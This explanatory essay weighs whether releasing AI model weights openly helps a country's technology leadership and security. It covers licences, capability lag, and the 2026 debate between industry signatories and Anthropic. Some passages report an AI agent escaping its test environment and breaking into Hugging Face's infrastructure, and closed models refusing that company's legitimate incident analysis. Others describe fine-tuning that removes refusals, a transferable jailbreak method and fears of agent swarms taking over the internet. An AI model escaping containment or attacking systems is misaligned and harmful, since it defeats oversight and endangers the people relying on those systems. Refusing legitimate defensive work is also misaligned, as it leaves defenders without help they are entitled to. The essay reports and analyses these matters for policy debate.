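# Whether releasing AI model weights openly strengthens a country's technology leadership and security

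## What it means to release a model's weights

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model that anyone can download and run, such as one of the Kimi models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, as a set of files. The developer of a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, keeps those files on computers it controls and lets other people use the model over the internet. People disagree, especially in the United States, about whether a country gains when its companies publish weights. In a July 2026 letter, more than 20 companies warned policymakers against restricting open models too early. Critics argue that publishing the most capable models' weights gives away a country's lead and irreversibly spreads dangerous abilities.

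### Weights, training and use

To run a language model, software turns text into numbers, passes them through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for every token, or word fragment, that could come next. The model's architecture specifies these steps, and its weights are the numbers that the software multiplies by. The largest models have trillions of weights.

Developers set a model's weights by training it. They start with random numbers, have the model predict the next token in a passage, measure the error, and adjust every weight slightly to reduce that error. They repeat this over trillions of tokens, then train the model further on sample answers and on tasks that a program can grade. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, a Moonshot model from January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations.

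Running a trained model doesn't change its weights and costs far less than training it. A common rule of thumb is that each token takes two operations for each weight in use. Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, uses 104 billion weights at a time, according to *Vergleich von Modellen mit offenen Gewichten*, a ranking by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis. Each token therefore takes around 200 billion operations. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the trained model and pays only to run it.

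A customer of a closed model sends every request to machines the developer controls. The developer can log the request, filter it, refuse it, ban the customer, raise the price or retire the model. Someone who holds the weights can run the model on their own machines and keep their documents there. *Rethinking the Open-source AI Debate*, from the American Action Forum, reports that the telephone company AT&T now uses open models for about a quarter of its AI work and expects the share to reach 80 percent. AT&T's reasons include lower costs and control over its data.

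The holder of the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to change its behaviour. A hospital might do this to teach the model its own style of clinical notes. The same technique removes the refusals that a developer trained into the model, with what *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) calls minimal cost and effort. The paper also cites research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safety training. Some closed developers sell fine-tuning as a service, but they see the examples and keep the altered model. With open weights, the user keeps the altered model and can pass it on to anyone.

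### Degrees of openness

Developers can choose from several kinds of access, ranging from open to closed. Epoch AI sorts models by the kind of access their developers give, and the table below uses its categories in every row except the last. An API, or application programming interface, lets a customer's own software send requests to a hosted model.

| Access | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
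| Unreleased | Only what the developer reports | AI Co-Mathematician (Google DeepMind, 2026) |
| Hosted, no API | A finished product to chat with | Inflection-1 (Inflection AI, 2023) |
| API | Requests from their own software | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI, 2026) |
| Weights, non-commercial | Files they may not use for business | Baichuan-7B (Baichuan, 2023) |
| Weights, restricted use | Files with conditions attached | Llama 2-70B (Meta, 2023) |
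| Weights, unrestricted | Files for almost any purpose | GLM-5 (Z.ai, 2026) |
| Weights, data and code | The means to rebuild the model | OLMo (Allen Institute for AI) |

Few developers release as much as the last row describes. Artificial Analysis (2025) scored models from 0 to 100 on how freely their developers share weights, training data and methods. OLMo came first with 89, and one of Nvidia's Nemotron models reached 67. OpenAI's gpt-oss has downloadable weights under a permissive licence, but the company disclosed little else about it.

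The best-known attempt to define open source within this range comes from the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software. Its Open Source AI Definition, published in October 2024, requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose without asking permission. The developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. The developer may withhold data that it cannot legally share, such as medical records, if it describes the data fully.

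Most famous "open" models fail this test. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* reports that volunteers passed Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5. The models that failed include Meta's Llama 2, xAI's Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral, because of missing components, incompatible licences or both. BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would probably have passed with different legal terms. OSPO Alliance (2025), a European network for open-source management, adds IBM's Granite to the failures. The Initiative does not treat these results as certificates, and the models are old, but Artificial Analysis found at the end of 2025 that developers still shared weights far more readily than data.

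Some critics think the definition requires too little. In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier argues that training data is a neural network's source code, so a definition that allows the data to be secret makes no sense. The Initiative replies that engineers who modify a trained model do not necessarily use the raw data, and that requiring all of it would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. Both sides agree that downloadable weights alone do not make a model open source.

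In everyday usage, a model is open source if people can download its weights. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* uses this definition, as do many companies and journalists. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, complains that open-weight models benefit from the good reputation of open-source software while offering few of its advantages. He has a point about transparency. Programmers can read the source code of the Linux operating system's core, correct a line and rebuild the program, but they cannot read a model's weights that way, because the weights are a list of numbers produced by training. The Open Source Initiative notes that without the training code and intermediate versions, outside researchers cannot replicate how the developer made the model. Marcus goes too far if he means that users gain little,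 since most of what businesses want from a model is to run, fine-tune and redistribute it. The difference between open-weight and open-source matters more for arguments that draw conclusions about AI from the history of open-source software.

### Licences and recall

A licence sets the legal terms for using the files. Some developers choose a standard software licence, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. Others write their own, and the download page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* lists a licence specific to that model. Such terms can constrain a company that has assets and a reputation to lose, but they do little against people who are willing to break them, because the developer has no technical means of stopping a copy from running. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited military use, but Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that people in China used the models for military purposes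 anyway.

The same lack of control makes a release permanent. If the developer of a closed model discovers a dangerous flaw, it can add a filter the same day or withdraw the model. A developer that has published the weights can take down its own page and issue a corrected version, but it cannot change or delete the copies that others have already made. The same is true of open-source software, but most users of a faulty program want the repair because the fault exposes them to attack, while a person who wants to misuse a model will keep the unrepaired version.

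A company can sell access to a model before it releases the weights, as Moonshot did with its latest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot offered the model through its paid service on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November, as the software developer Simon Willison (2026) recorded in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Until it published the weights, the company could still have changed the model or cancelled the release.

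Many users value open weights partly because their release is permanent. The supplier cannot cut off customers by withdrawing the model, and a business or government that builds on downloaded weights knows that the model will behave next year as it does now.

### What it takes to run one

A model's size determines who can run it on their own computer. A weight in the usual 16-bit format takes two bytes, so Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B, with 27 billion weights, needs about 54 gigabytes of memory. Compressing the weights to four bits each usually reduces quality somewhat, but it shrinks the model to around 14 gigabytes, which fits on a gaming graphics card.

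Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights. According to 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a report on the Chinese technology site ITHome, they fill about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes after compression, and a single machine with consumer graphics cards has essentially no chance of running the model. Holding the compressed file in memory would take eighteen data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each. Most users therefore rent the model from a company that has the hardware. Artificial Analysis lists well over a dozen such hosts, including Databricks. A host can log and filter requests as a closed developer does, but a customer who dislikes its rules can move to another host, and a large company or a state can buy the chips and run the model without a host.

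Hardware is a temporary barrier to running capable models. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of the best models of any kind within a year. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects this finding and the group's later measurements.

### Who makes the leading open models, and how far they trail

Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models. In the Artificial Analysis ranking of November 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 46 on an index built from nine tests. DeepSeek's best model follows at 33 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 at 32. The best American model, from the start-up Thinking Machines, scores 31, and the best European model, from the French company Mistral, scores 26. Moonshot's lead is unusually large, so people who write about "open models" in late 2026 are often describing only its product.

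Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones by the capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model matching it. Epoch AI calculated this lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 by taking the best open-weight model available that day and finding the most recent date on which the overall leader was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months. This standard was lenient, because an open-weight model only had to beat the older leader in at least 5 percent of statistical resamplings of the scores. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the lag grew to six months.

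A newer measurement gives a shorter lag for the best model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December and Amazon's open-weight Ergo 177 days behind.

The gap in points depends heavily on the test. Willison reported in October that Artificial Analysis had given Kimi K3.1 Pro 55 points, with only one closed model ahead of it, at 58. By early December the model trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Part of the change came from a revision of the index's tests, which lowered Kimi's own score from 55 to 46.

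Three or four months is probably a low estimate of the lag. Developers can tune a model to public tests, and Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private ones. An earlier analysis of 17 tests, *How far behind are open models*, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. In *Import AI 465*, Jack Clark saw signs of such tuning in Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, though he co-founded the closed developer Anthropic and so has a commercial interest in the comparison. Kimi K3.1 Pro came within one percentage point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of work in a computer terminal, but ranked only thirteenth among all models on Agent Arena, which infers quality from real use in users' own sessions. The lag also varies by skill, and Epoch AI found it was about seven months for reasoning about furniture assembly and six to seven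 for hacking. And closed developers sometimes keep their best models unreleased, so these comparisons miss part of their lead.

It is harder to say whether the gap is closing. In 2024, Epoch AI reported a lag of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Using a different method, it later reported an average of three months for January 2023 to October 2025, and its figure for early 2026 is slightly higher, at four months. A lag of between three and ten months, depending on what one measures, fits the evidence better than any trend does.

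### What "leadership" and "security" can mean

People who argue about open weights often use "technology leadership" to mean different things. A country may lead because its developers have the most capable model. By the measurements above, American companies lead in this sense by months. A country may also lead because its models are the most widely used, and the ranking can differ on this measure. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) describes Chinese developers competing with models that are good enough for many tasks and cost up to 50 times less. The American Action Forum suggests that countries supplying such models could gain influence over technical standards.

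Leadership can also mean profit. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* raises the possibility that cheap and capable open models turn AI models into a commodity, which would be disastrous for the leading closed developers' margins. The money would then go to companies that sell what free models need, such as chips and hosting, and those companies may be in another country. Lastly, leadership can mean the power to keep a capability from a rival or to threaten to cut off access. A developer gives up this power over a model when it publishes the weights, even if it gains many users.

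"Security" covers at least three aims. The first is to prevent criminals, terrorists and hostile states from using AI to harm a country's people, networks or infrastructure. The second is military advantage, which is relative. If a release improves two rival armies equally, the army that was ahead loses some of its relative advantage, even though neither has become weaker. The third is independence from foreign suppliers that could raise prices, read sensitive data or stop the service. Downloaded weights largely achieve this third aim, even when they come from a rival, because the rival cannot take them back, but they don't guarantee access to the next version.

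These aims can conflict within a single decision. In 2026 an AI agent running on OpenAI's models escaped its test environment and broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. American Action Forum says Hugging Face first tried to analyse the intrusion with a closed model, but the model's safeguards blocked the work. Hugging Face then ran an open-weight model from Z.ai on its own machines. This kept the data in house but meant relying on a Chinese developer to help protect the company from attack.

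## The case that open weights strengthen a country

In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models. Moonshot had just announced Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models, and had promised to publish its weights on 27 July. Much of the American technology industry answered with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July. Nvidia's copy has 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face, the Linux Foundation and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

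OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the leading American sellers of closed models, did not sign at first. OpenAI and Google joined over the weekend. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the same text with more signatories, listed more than 270 names by 3 August, including Amazon's. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes Anthropic as the only frontier lab that declined. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in the company's *Our position on open-weights models*.

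Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) points out that the signatories never mention China. Their arguments therefore support two separate policies: letting Americans use open models from any country, and encouraging American companies to release their own.

### Spread, cost and control

The signatories write that open-source software now supports most of the internet and underlies systems at the largest technology companies, the US military and federal agencies. Generations of American engineers and entrepreneurs built on it, and the signatories expect open weights to play a similar part in AI. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that Linux and Android, both open systems, became the basis of highly profitable products, though it calls the analogy imperfect.

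They then argue that American leadership "will be judged not by one frontier AI model" but by how widely AI spreads through the economy. A country gains when its factories, hospitals and farms use AI, and much of that work doesn't need the most capable model. Frank gives an economic reason for this view in *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI*. He divides the industry into energy, chips, cloud computing, models and applications, and argues that applications created nearly all the value in the internet era. He expects most AI applications to run on open models. One of his examples is the AI assistant Lindy, whose makers replaced Anthropic's Claude Sonnet with DeepSeek's V4 Flash to save money. Chinese officials may have reached a similar view. The Brookings fellow Kyle Chan (2026) told a congressional committee that their goal is to put AI to use rather than to build artificial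 general intelligence.

Faster spread of AI may slow progress at the frontier. In *Kimi K3*, an article in his newsletter Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert agrees with Dean Ball of OpenAI that open models are "decelerationist" for the leading labs. Cheap alternatives cut the labs' profits, so they have less to spend on the next model, and investors value them less. Lambert thinks the slowdown is worth accepting because more businesses get AI, fewer companies control it, and society has longer to prepare for stronger models. He still wants American companies to make the best models, and expects that they will. A government that cares most about having the most capable model could accept his economic argument but decide that the slowdown outweighs these benefits.

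Another argument for open weights is that they lower costs. Several companies can host the same open model, so they have to compete on price, and customers can reserve expensive closed models for the hardest tasks. Michele Catasta, president of the AI coding company Replit, said that Chinese models could apply "some price pressure" and that everyone in the industry would welcome it (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*).

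Open weights also protect customers from depending on one supplier, and a company that adapts an open model can change hosts without losing that work. Brookings adds that a model running inside a vehicle or a rescue drone avoids the delay of sending data to a distant server and keeps working when the connection fails. Anyone can also build a harness, the software that turns a model into a product for a particular task, around an open model. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, is an example of a harness, though the model it uses is closed.

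Amodei agrees that open weights expand access, give customers more control and strengthen competition for at least some uses. But an American hospital gets these benefits from a Chinese model as readily as from an American one, so they are better reasons to allow open models than to release American ones.

### The security argument

The signatories also argue that defenders need AI as capable as the attackers'. Supporters cite the break-in at Hugging Face, where Anthropic's closed models Claude Opus and Fable refused to help investigate. Brookings quotes Hugging Face's complaint that the models' safeguards "treated reverse-engineering an exploit the same as launching one". Hugging Face used Z.ai's open model to analyse more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions, according to Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*. Lambert warns that restricting open weights would make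 such cases worse, because American defenders would have models that refuse security work while attackers abroad used strong Chinese models to probe American systems.

The Hugging Face case is good evidence that safeguards can obstruct a legitimate defender, but weaker evidence for public release, since a closed developer could offer vetted defenders a version that refuses fewer requests. Nvidia objects to relying on any outside supplier, arguing that defenders who cannot run and adapt AI on their own machines are constrained "at exactly the moment speed matters most".

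Supporters also argue that outside scrutiny makes models safer. Researchers who hold the weights can test a model as often as they like, study its internal workings and try out new safeguards. Users of a closed model see only its answers, and it may fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. Amodei doubts that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely and wants developers to test all sufficiently capable models before release. Scrutiny also helps less after release, because the developer cannot recall flawed copies.

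Finally, the signatories warn that a few closed providers become single points of failure. If thousands of organisations depend on one company's model, a breach, a fault or a political decision can affect them all at once. In June 2026 the Trump administration effectively forced Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market, citing security concerns. *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (Constantin, 2026) contends that Anthropic then made the same argument on its own behalf. The government could not have withdrawn a model that users had already downloaded. Businesses that depend on a model benefit from this, but it is also the main objection to release for officials who believe the model is dangerous.

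### What the signatories concede and request

The letter's signatories acknowledge "real and distinct risks", and accept that a developer loses control of weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They reject prohibition as a remedy and prefer protections that respond to demonstrated harms.

They ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, and to invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation methods. They also ask it to avoid "premature restrictions" that would stifle competition or drive innovation overseas. They don't say what evidence would justify a restriction, so their position on future, more dangerous models is unclear.

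Their last request concerns distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. They call it a common and legitimate way to improve and evaluate models. They distinguish it from "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models", and want targeted legal and commercial rules to address those efforts. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, found this support for distillation the only surprising part of the letter.

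That week a White House official, Michael Kratsios, had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to build Kimi K3, according to The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights*. Legitimate and illegitimate distillation are hard to tell apart in practice because the technique can be identical. A company may distil its own large model into a cheaper one, or it may harvest a rival's answers against the rival's wishes. The difference is in permission and law. Amodei also favours targeted rules, so the dispute is mostly about what those rules should prohibit and how strictly to enforce them.

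### Why it might matter who makes the open models

In August 2025, a year before the letter, Lambert launched the ATOM Project (American Truly Open Models) with the Interconnects essay *Towards American Truly Open Models*. He argued that America should build its own open models because most academics cannot afford to train a leading model, so they experiment on one that somebody else has released, generally the best available. Their papers, tools and students' skills then accumulate around that model. Much of the research on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a method that trains models on problems with checkable answers, used Alibaba's Qwen models for this reason.

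Lambert argues that the wider research community's work matters most in the long run, because it explores ideas that may prove useful in two, five or ten years, while closed labs devote most of their resources to their next model. Google researchers published the Transformer, the architecture behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and Lambert says that Chinese companies now publish openly more than American ones do. Because Chinese open models were overtaking American ones in performance and new adoption, he expected talent and follow-on work to move too.

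As a remedy, he proposed at least one American lab, and preferably several, devoted to open models and equipped with 10,000 or more leading AI chips. He warned against dividing the money among many small projects, because none of them would have enough computing power to train a leading model. He also wanted developers to release training data, code and intermediate versions along with the weights, so that American researchers would know exactly how the models were made.

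The evidence since then is mixed. In July 2026 Lambert still ranked Anthropic and OpenAI above Moonshot, although America had lost its lead in open models by the previous summer. But he estimated that the gap had narrowed to three to five months, from six to nine. Kimi K3 shows how open research feeds into products. It uses a method related to Gated Delta Networks, which academics helped develop and which first appeared in late 2024. Related designs are used in Alibaba's Qwen and Nvidia's Nemotron models. Published ideas evidently reach companies in both countries, so any national advantage has to come from having the skilled people and being first to use their work.

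Even Lambert does not want developers to release everything at once. He thinks that releasing the weights of Anthropic's Mythos in July 2026 would have done relatively little harm. But he expects much stronger models, and he says it is safer for the best ones to stay closed for several months before similar open models arrive. He writes that an open model with no rival at its level would pose serious risks.

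### Why a ban on Chinese models might backfire

Brookings compares a ban on Chinese open models to the American tariffs that keep out Chinese electric cars. It argues that the tariffs raised prices and reduced choice for American drivers, weakened innovation at home and accelerated Chinese dominance elsewhere. It says a ban on models would similarly shelter American developers from competition and invite retaliation, while people in other countries kept choosing the best models they could get. Brookings would rather see American companies build open models good enough to win those users.

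The comparison is plausible but incomplete. Brookings does not estimate how many foreign buyers Chinese carmakers would have won without the tariffs, and their low prices might have won those buyers anyway. A model is also harder to keep out than a car. The Atlantic Council asks how a ban would treat a Chinese model that runs on an American company's own servers, or one that an American start-up has improved. Amodei says a ban on use by American businesses would do nothing about misuse, because criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

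Relying on Chinese releases has its own risk. Jason Hsu, writing for the Hudson Institute, says Chinese authorities have reportedly discussed restricting foreign access to some of the country's most advanced models. He also opposes an American ban and wants the United States and its allies to build and deploy their own open models at scale.

### Who stands to profit

Most of the signatories would make money if open models spread. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？* (吕, 2026) reports that the company plans to spend $26 billion over five years on developing open-weight models and the business around them. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI but also rents out cloud computing, so open models reduce its dependence on one supplier. Meta can use free models to undercut rivals' subscriptions. Venture investors back start-ups that cannot afford to train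 a large model themselves, and companies such as Replit build products on other developers' models.

The closed labs have a financial interest too, because OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public and cheap open models threaten their margins. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both were warning policymakers about powerful open weights. OpenAI signed the letter within days. Forlini suggests that the company may have feared that the government would decide which models companies can offer.

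These interests are a reason to check the signatories' claims, but they don't make the claims false. Nvidia would sell more chips if open models spread, whether or not those models helped defenders. Groups with less to sell have made similar arguments. R Street Institute's *Open-Source AI in America* urged policymakers in 2025 to treat open-source AI as a national security priority. The signatories' interests matter most where they offer no evidence for a claim, and their letter contains no measurements.

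### Which claims evidence can test

Much of the case depends on facts that analysts can check. They can study the history of open-source software to learn who profited from it and whether the users of a shared technology gained more than its makers. They can compare prices to see whether open models make AI cheaper. They can also track which models researchers choose to see where follow-on work is concentrated, although it will take years to learn whether that work gives a country a lasting lead.

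To test the security claims, researchers can compare how much a model helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. They can also check whether outsiders find more flaws in open models than in closed ones and get them fixed. They can use records of breaches, outages and government orders to see how often closed services fail their customers, and whether those customers had open models good enough to switch to.

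The claim that leadership depends on how widely a technology spreads rests partly on how leadership is defined. Evidence can show how much wider use raises productivity, but governments must still decide how much military advantage or protection from misuse they would give up for that gain. Nobody can test whether a restriction is "premature" until its opponents say which capability or harm would justify one.

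## The case for withholding the most capable weights

Most people who want developers to withhold weights oppose publishing models that could help people kill or cause disruption on a large scale, rather than open models in general. In Anthropic's July statement, Amodei called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist who now campaigns for caution, said in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (2025) that his research group uses open models.

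Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argued for withholding the most capable weights in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, before today's most worrying models existed, when GPT-4 was new and Meta had just released Llama 2. They granted that open release had so far done much more good than harm, and thought that existing models were arguably not yet capable of the worst harms. But they expected some models in the near future to be so dangerous that the risks of open release would outweigh the benefits, and concluded that developers should not publish those models' weights, "at least not initially".

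### Deciding once, without knowing

A developer can monitor use, ban users or withdraw a model only while it controls access. Once it publishes the weights, the only protections left are those built into the model files, which users can alter. For example, according to Seger and colleagues, users could remove the safety filter from Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, by deleting one line of code. Training a model to refuse harmful requests gives protection that takes more work to remove, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chairs, confirms that fine-tuning can disable it.

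A developer cannot recall weights after releasing them, so it has to judge the risks beforehand, including those from uses that nobody has invented yet. A model can become more dangerous after release, because people may fine-tune it in new ways or connect it to tools that let it run code and act by itself. Seger and colleagues cite AutoGPT, a program that turned OpenAI's question-answering models into agents that pursued a goal over many steps, without changing the models' weights.

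Testing before release reduces this uncertainty but doesn't remove it. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, told Canada's House of Commons that current tests can prove a system dangerous but cannot prove it safe (quoted in Zhang 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). In the same month, February 2026, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that its Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction, but offered the model to the public anyway. A developer can tolerate that much doubt about a closed model because it can monitor how people use the model, which it cannot do with an open one.

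An open release also gives the weights to every state and criminal group at once. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes the risks from misuse of open models as spreading "internationally and irreversibly". Most of these groups could never train such a model. Seger and colleagues estimated that Meta spent $1.7 million to $3.4 million on computing to train the largest Llama 2, while anyone could rent the chips to run it for about $4 an hour. Running a model for millions of customers is expensive, but an attacker may need only a few good answers, such as the location of one serious flaw in a power company's software.

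Open weights can weaken the protections of closed models too. In 2023 researchers used the weights of two open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2, to find strings of characters that made the models obey harmful requests. According to Seger and colleagues, the same method worked against GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude, whose weights the researchers did not have.

### Why critics reject the software comparison

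Critics of release accept the account of open-source software's history in the letter that Nvidia organised, but they think models differ from software in ways that matter for security.

Seger and colleagues base their case on earlier work by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, who asked when publishing something helps defenders more than attackers. Publishing a software flaw usually helps defenders because attackers would probably have found the flaw anyway, a programmer can usually fix it completely, and automatic updates deliver the fix to users. These reasons are all weaker for a highly capable model. Most attackers could not have built the model themselves. Researchers understand too little about how models work internally to be sure of finding the source of a problem, so their fixes tend to be partial. Nobody can make users install a corrected version.

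Even users who mean no harm may not want a safety update, because it often stops a model from doing something. Seger and colleagues point out that an artist who uses an image generator to make nudes has a reason to keep the old version.

They call their conclusion tentative and concede that software flaws are fixed less reliably than the comparison implies, since developers who build on open-source code often fail to install patches. The comparison also treats flaws in a model, such as biased answers, like useful abilities that some people will abuse, such as finding holes in software. Defenders cannot remove that ability from every copy of a model, but they can still use the usual methods of software security to repair the programs it might attack.

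Biological vulnerabilities cannot be repaired in this way. Amodei worries that capable models may help people quickly turn viruses into pandemic weapons with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even if everything went well, as in Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that developed Covid-19 vaccines. The argument from irreversibility is therefore much stronger for biological weapons than for hacking.

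### Using a lead to prepare

If a dangerous ability will spread eventually, a developer that has it first can give defenders time to prepare. Anthropic tried this with Claude Mythos in April 2026. *Anthropic's Mythos cybersecurity capabilities require urgent international cooperation* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Mythos had found thousands of software flaws that the programs' makers didn't know about. Anthropic gave the model to a small group of firms so that they could secure important systems before attackers had anything similar. If it had published the weights instead, attackers could have started looking for the same flaws that day.

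Defenders have little time to prepare before open models catch up with closed ones. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). That is enough time for a software company to repair many flaws, but not for a health service to prepare for a new pathogen. In April, Bengio estimated that the Chinese models were about six months behind the American ones, and told Nolan that the gap did little to reduce the danger.

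In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed that companies slow the rate at which they make models more capable. In 2023 he saw little point in slowing down, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Now he thinks that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster, if developers spent it on safety research. He cites the break-in at Hugging Face as one reason for urgency, and fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

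Amodei's essay is about the pace of AI development rather than open weights, but the two are connected. He wants to slow development without giving up America's lead over China. If American companies published their strongest weights, their rivals would catch up immediately, and the companies would no longer have a lead that gave them time to be cautious.

Jake Gold, a software engineer, drew the opposite conclusion in *An open letter to Dario* (2026). He proposed a law requiring companies to publish the weights of every model they offer to the public, and argued that this would slow AI down. Lambert's point that cheap open models leave the leading labs with less to spend supports this argument. But Gold would exempt models kept for internal use, so a company could avoid the law by not selling its best model. The law would also spread any dangerous abilities the released models had.

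A more serious problem is that American companies control only their own releases. In Hall's *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubts that American restrictions can stop capable models from spreading. Critics of open release answer that limits must be international. Bengio wants an agreement that includes China. Amodei says that safety testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might cooperate against biological weapons because they threaten China too. Hedlin replies that the United States would negotiate more credibly if it had leading open models to restrict, because otherwise China might suspect that the Americans only wanted to hold back its industry.

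### Where they would draw the line

Seger and colleagues would withhold models that could cause significant physical harm or disrupt key functions of society. They illustrate the scale with other researchers' examples of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They don't expect the restriction on a model to be permanent, because a developer might safely publish a model it had kept closed as defences and safety methods improve.

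Amodei wants compulsory tests covering hacking, biological risks and alignment, meaning whether a model reliably does what its developers intend. Weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He says the results should determine whether open models are riskier, and mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio that might make them safer. He does not say what result should block a release.

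The leading companies already have their own capability thresholds, which Zhang describes as if-then commitments. A company might offer a model that passes one threshold only to verified users, and might not publicly release a model that passes a higher one. OpenAI applied its threshold to gpt-oss in August 2025. Its staff fine-tuned the model as an attacker might, found that the altered versions stayed below the company's "high" level, and published the weights. Zhang adds that gpt-oss came within 1.2 percentage points of a leading closed OpenAI model on a test of practical biology knowledge, so a model can pass while being nearly as capable as one the company keeps closed.

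*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* considers the point at which models start "significantly helping amateurs" to cause mass deaths. It estimates that releasing such models would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation. This figure is an average over good and bad outcomes, not a forecast for a typical year, and it rests on judgement rather than measurement. The essay doesn't treat it as decisive, because its author worries most about AI systems taking over and killing most or all of humanity, and thinks open models reduce that risk by helping safety researchers and alerting the public. Someone who shares those priorities could accept the estimate and still favour some releases.

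All these lines depend on someone's judgement of how dangerous a model is. CFG's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* calls for common standards with clear thresholds for open release, along with stronger safeguards and more resilient societies. It also warns supporters of openness that a single misuse "could end openness altogether".

### Commercial interest

Closed developers would profit if governments restricted the free models they compete with. In a statement quoted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng said that companies that would rather not compete with open source were exaggerating AI's dangers to win licensing rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was already winning the race that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to slow. The company was telling investors about a potential market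 of $30 trillion.

Amodei denies that he wants protection from competition, and has opposed the ban on Chinese models that would have provided it. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, doubts this denial, arguing that Anthropic's proposals would ban everything that makes open models good and noting that the company has never released one. Compulsory testing would burden open developers more, even under identical rules. A closed model could pass with filters and monitoring, while a realistic test of an open model has to assume that users will remove its safeguards. Whether that is unfair depends on whether open models are in fact more dangerous.

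Financial interest doesn't explain all of the support for withholding the most capable weights. Bengio has long supported open source and relies on open models for his research, and most of Seger's co-authors worked at universities and research institutes rather than AI companies.

### Who gets to decide

Closed access gives a few companies a great deal of power. Anthropic alone chose who could use Mythos, and the first companies it picked were all American. The Bank of England had to press for access on behalf of British banks. Bengio is among those who object, and complained to Nolan that "private individuals are deciding the fate of infrastructure for everyone else".

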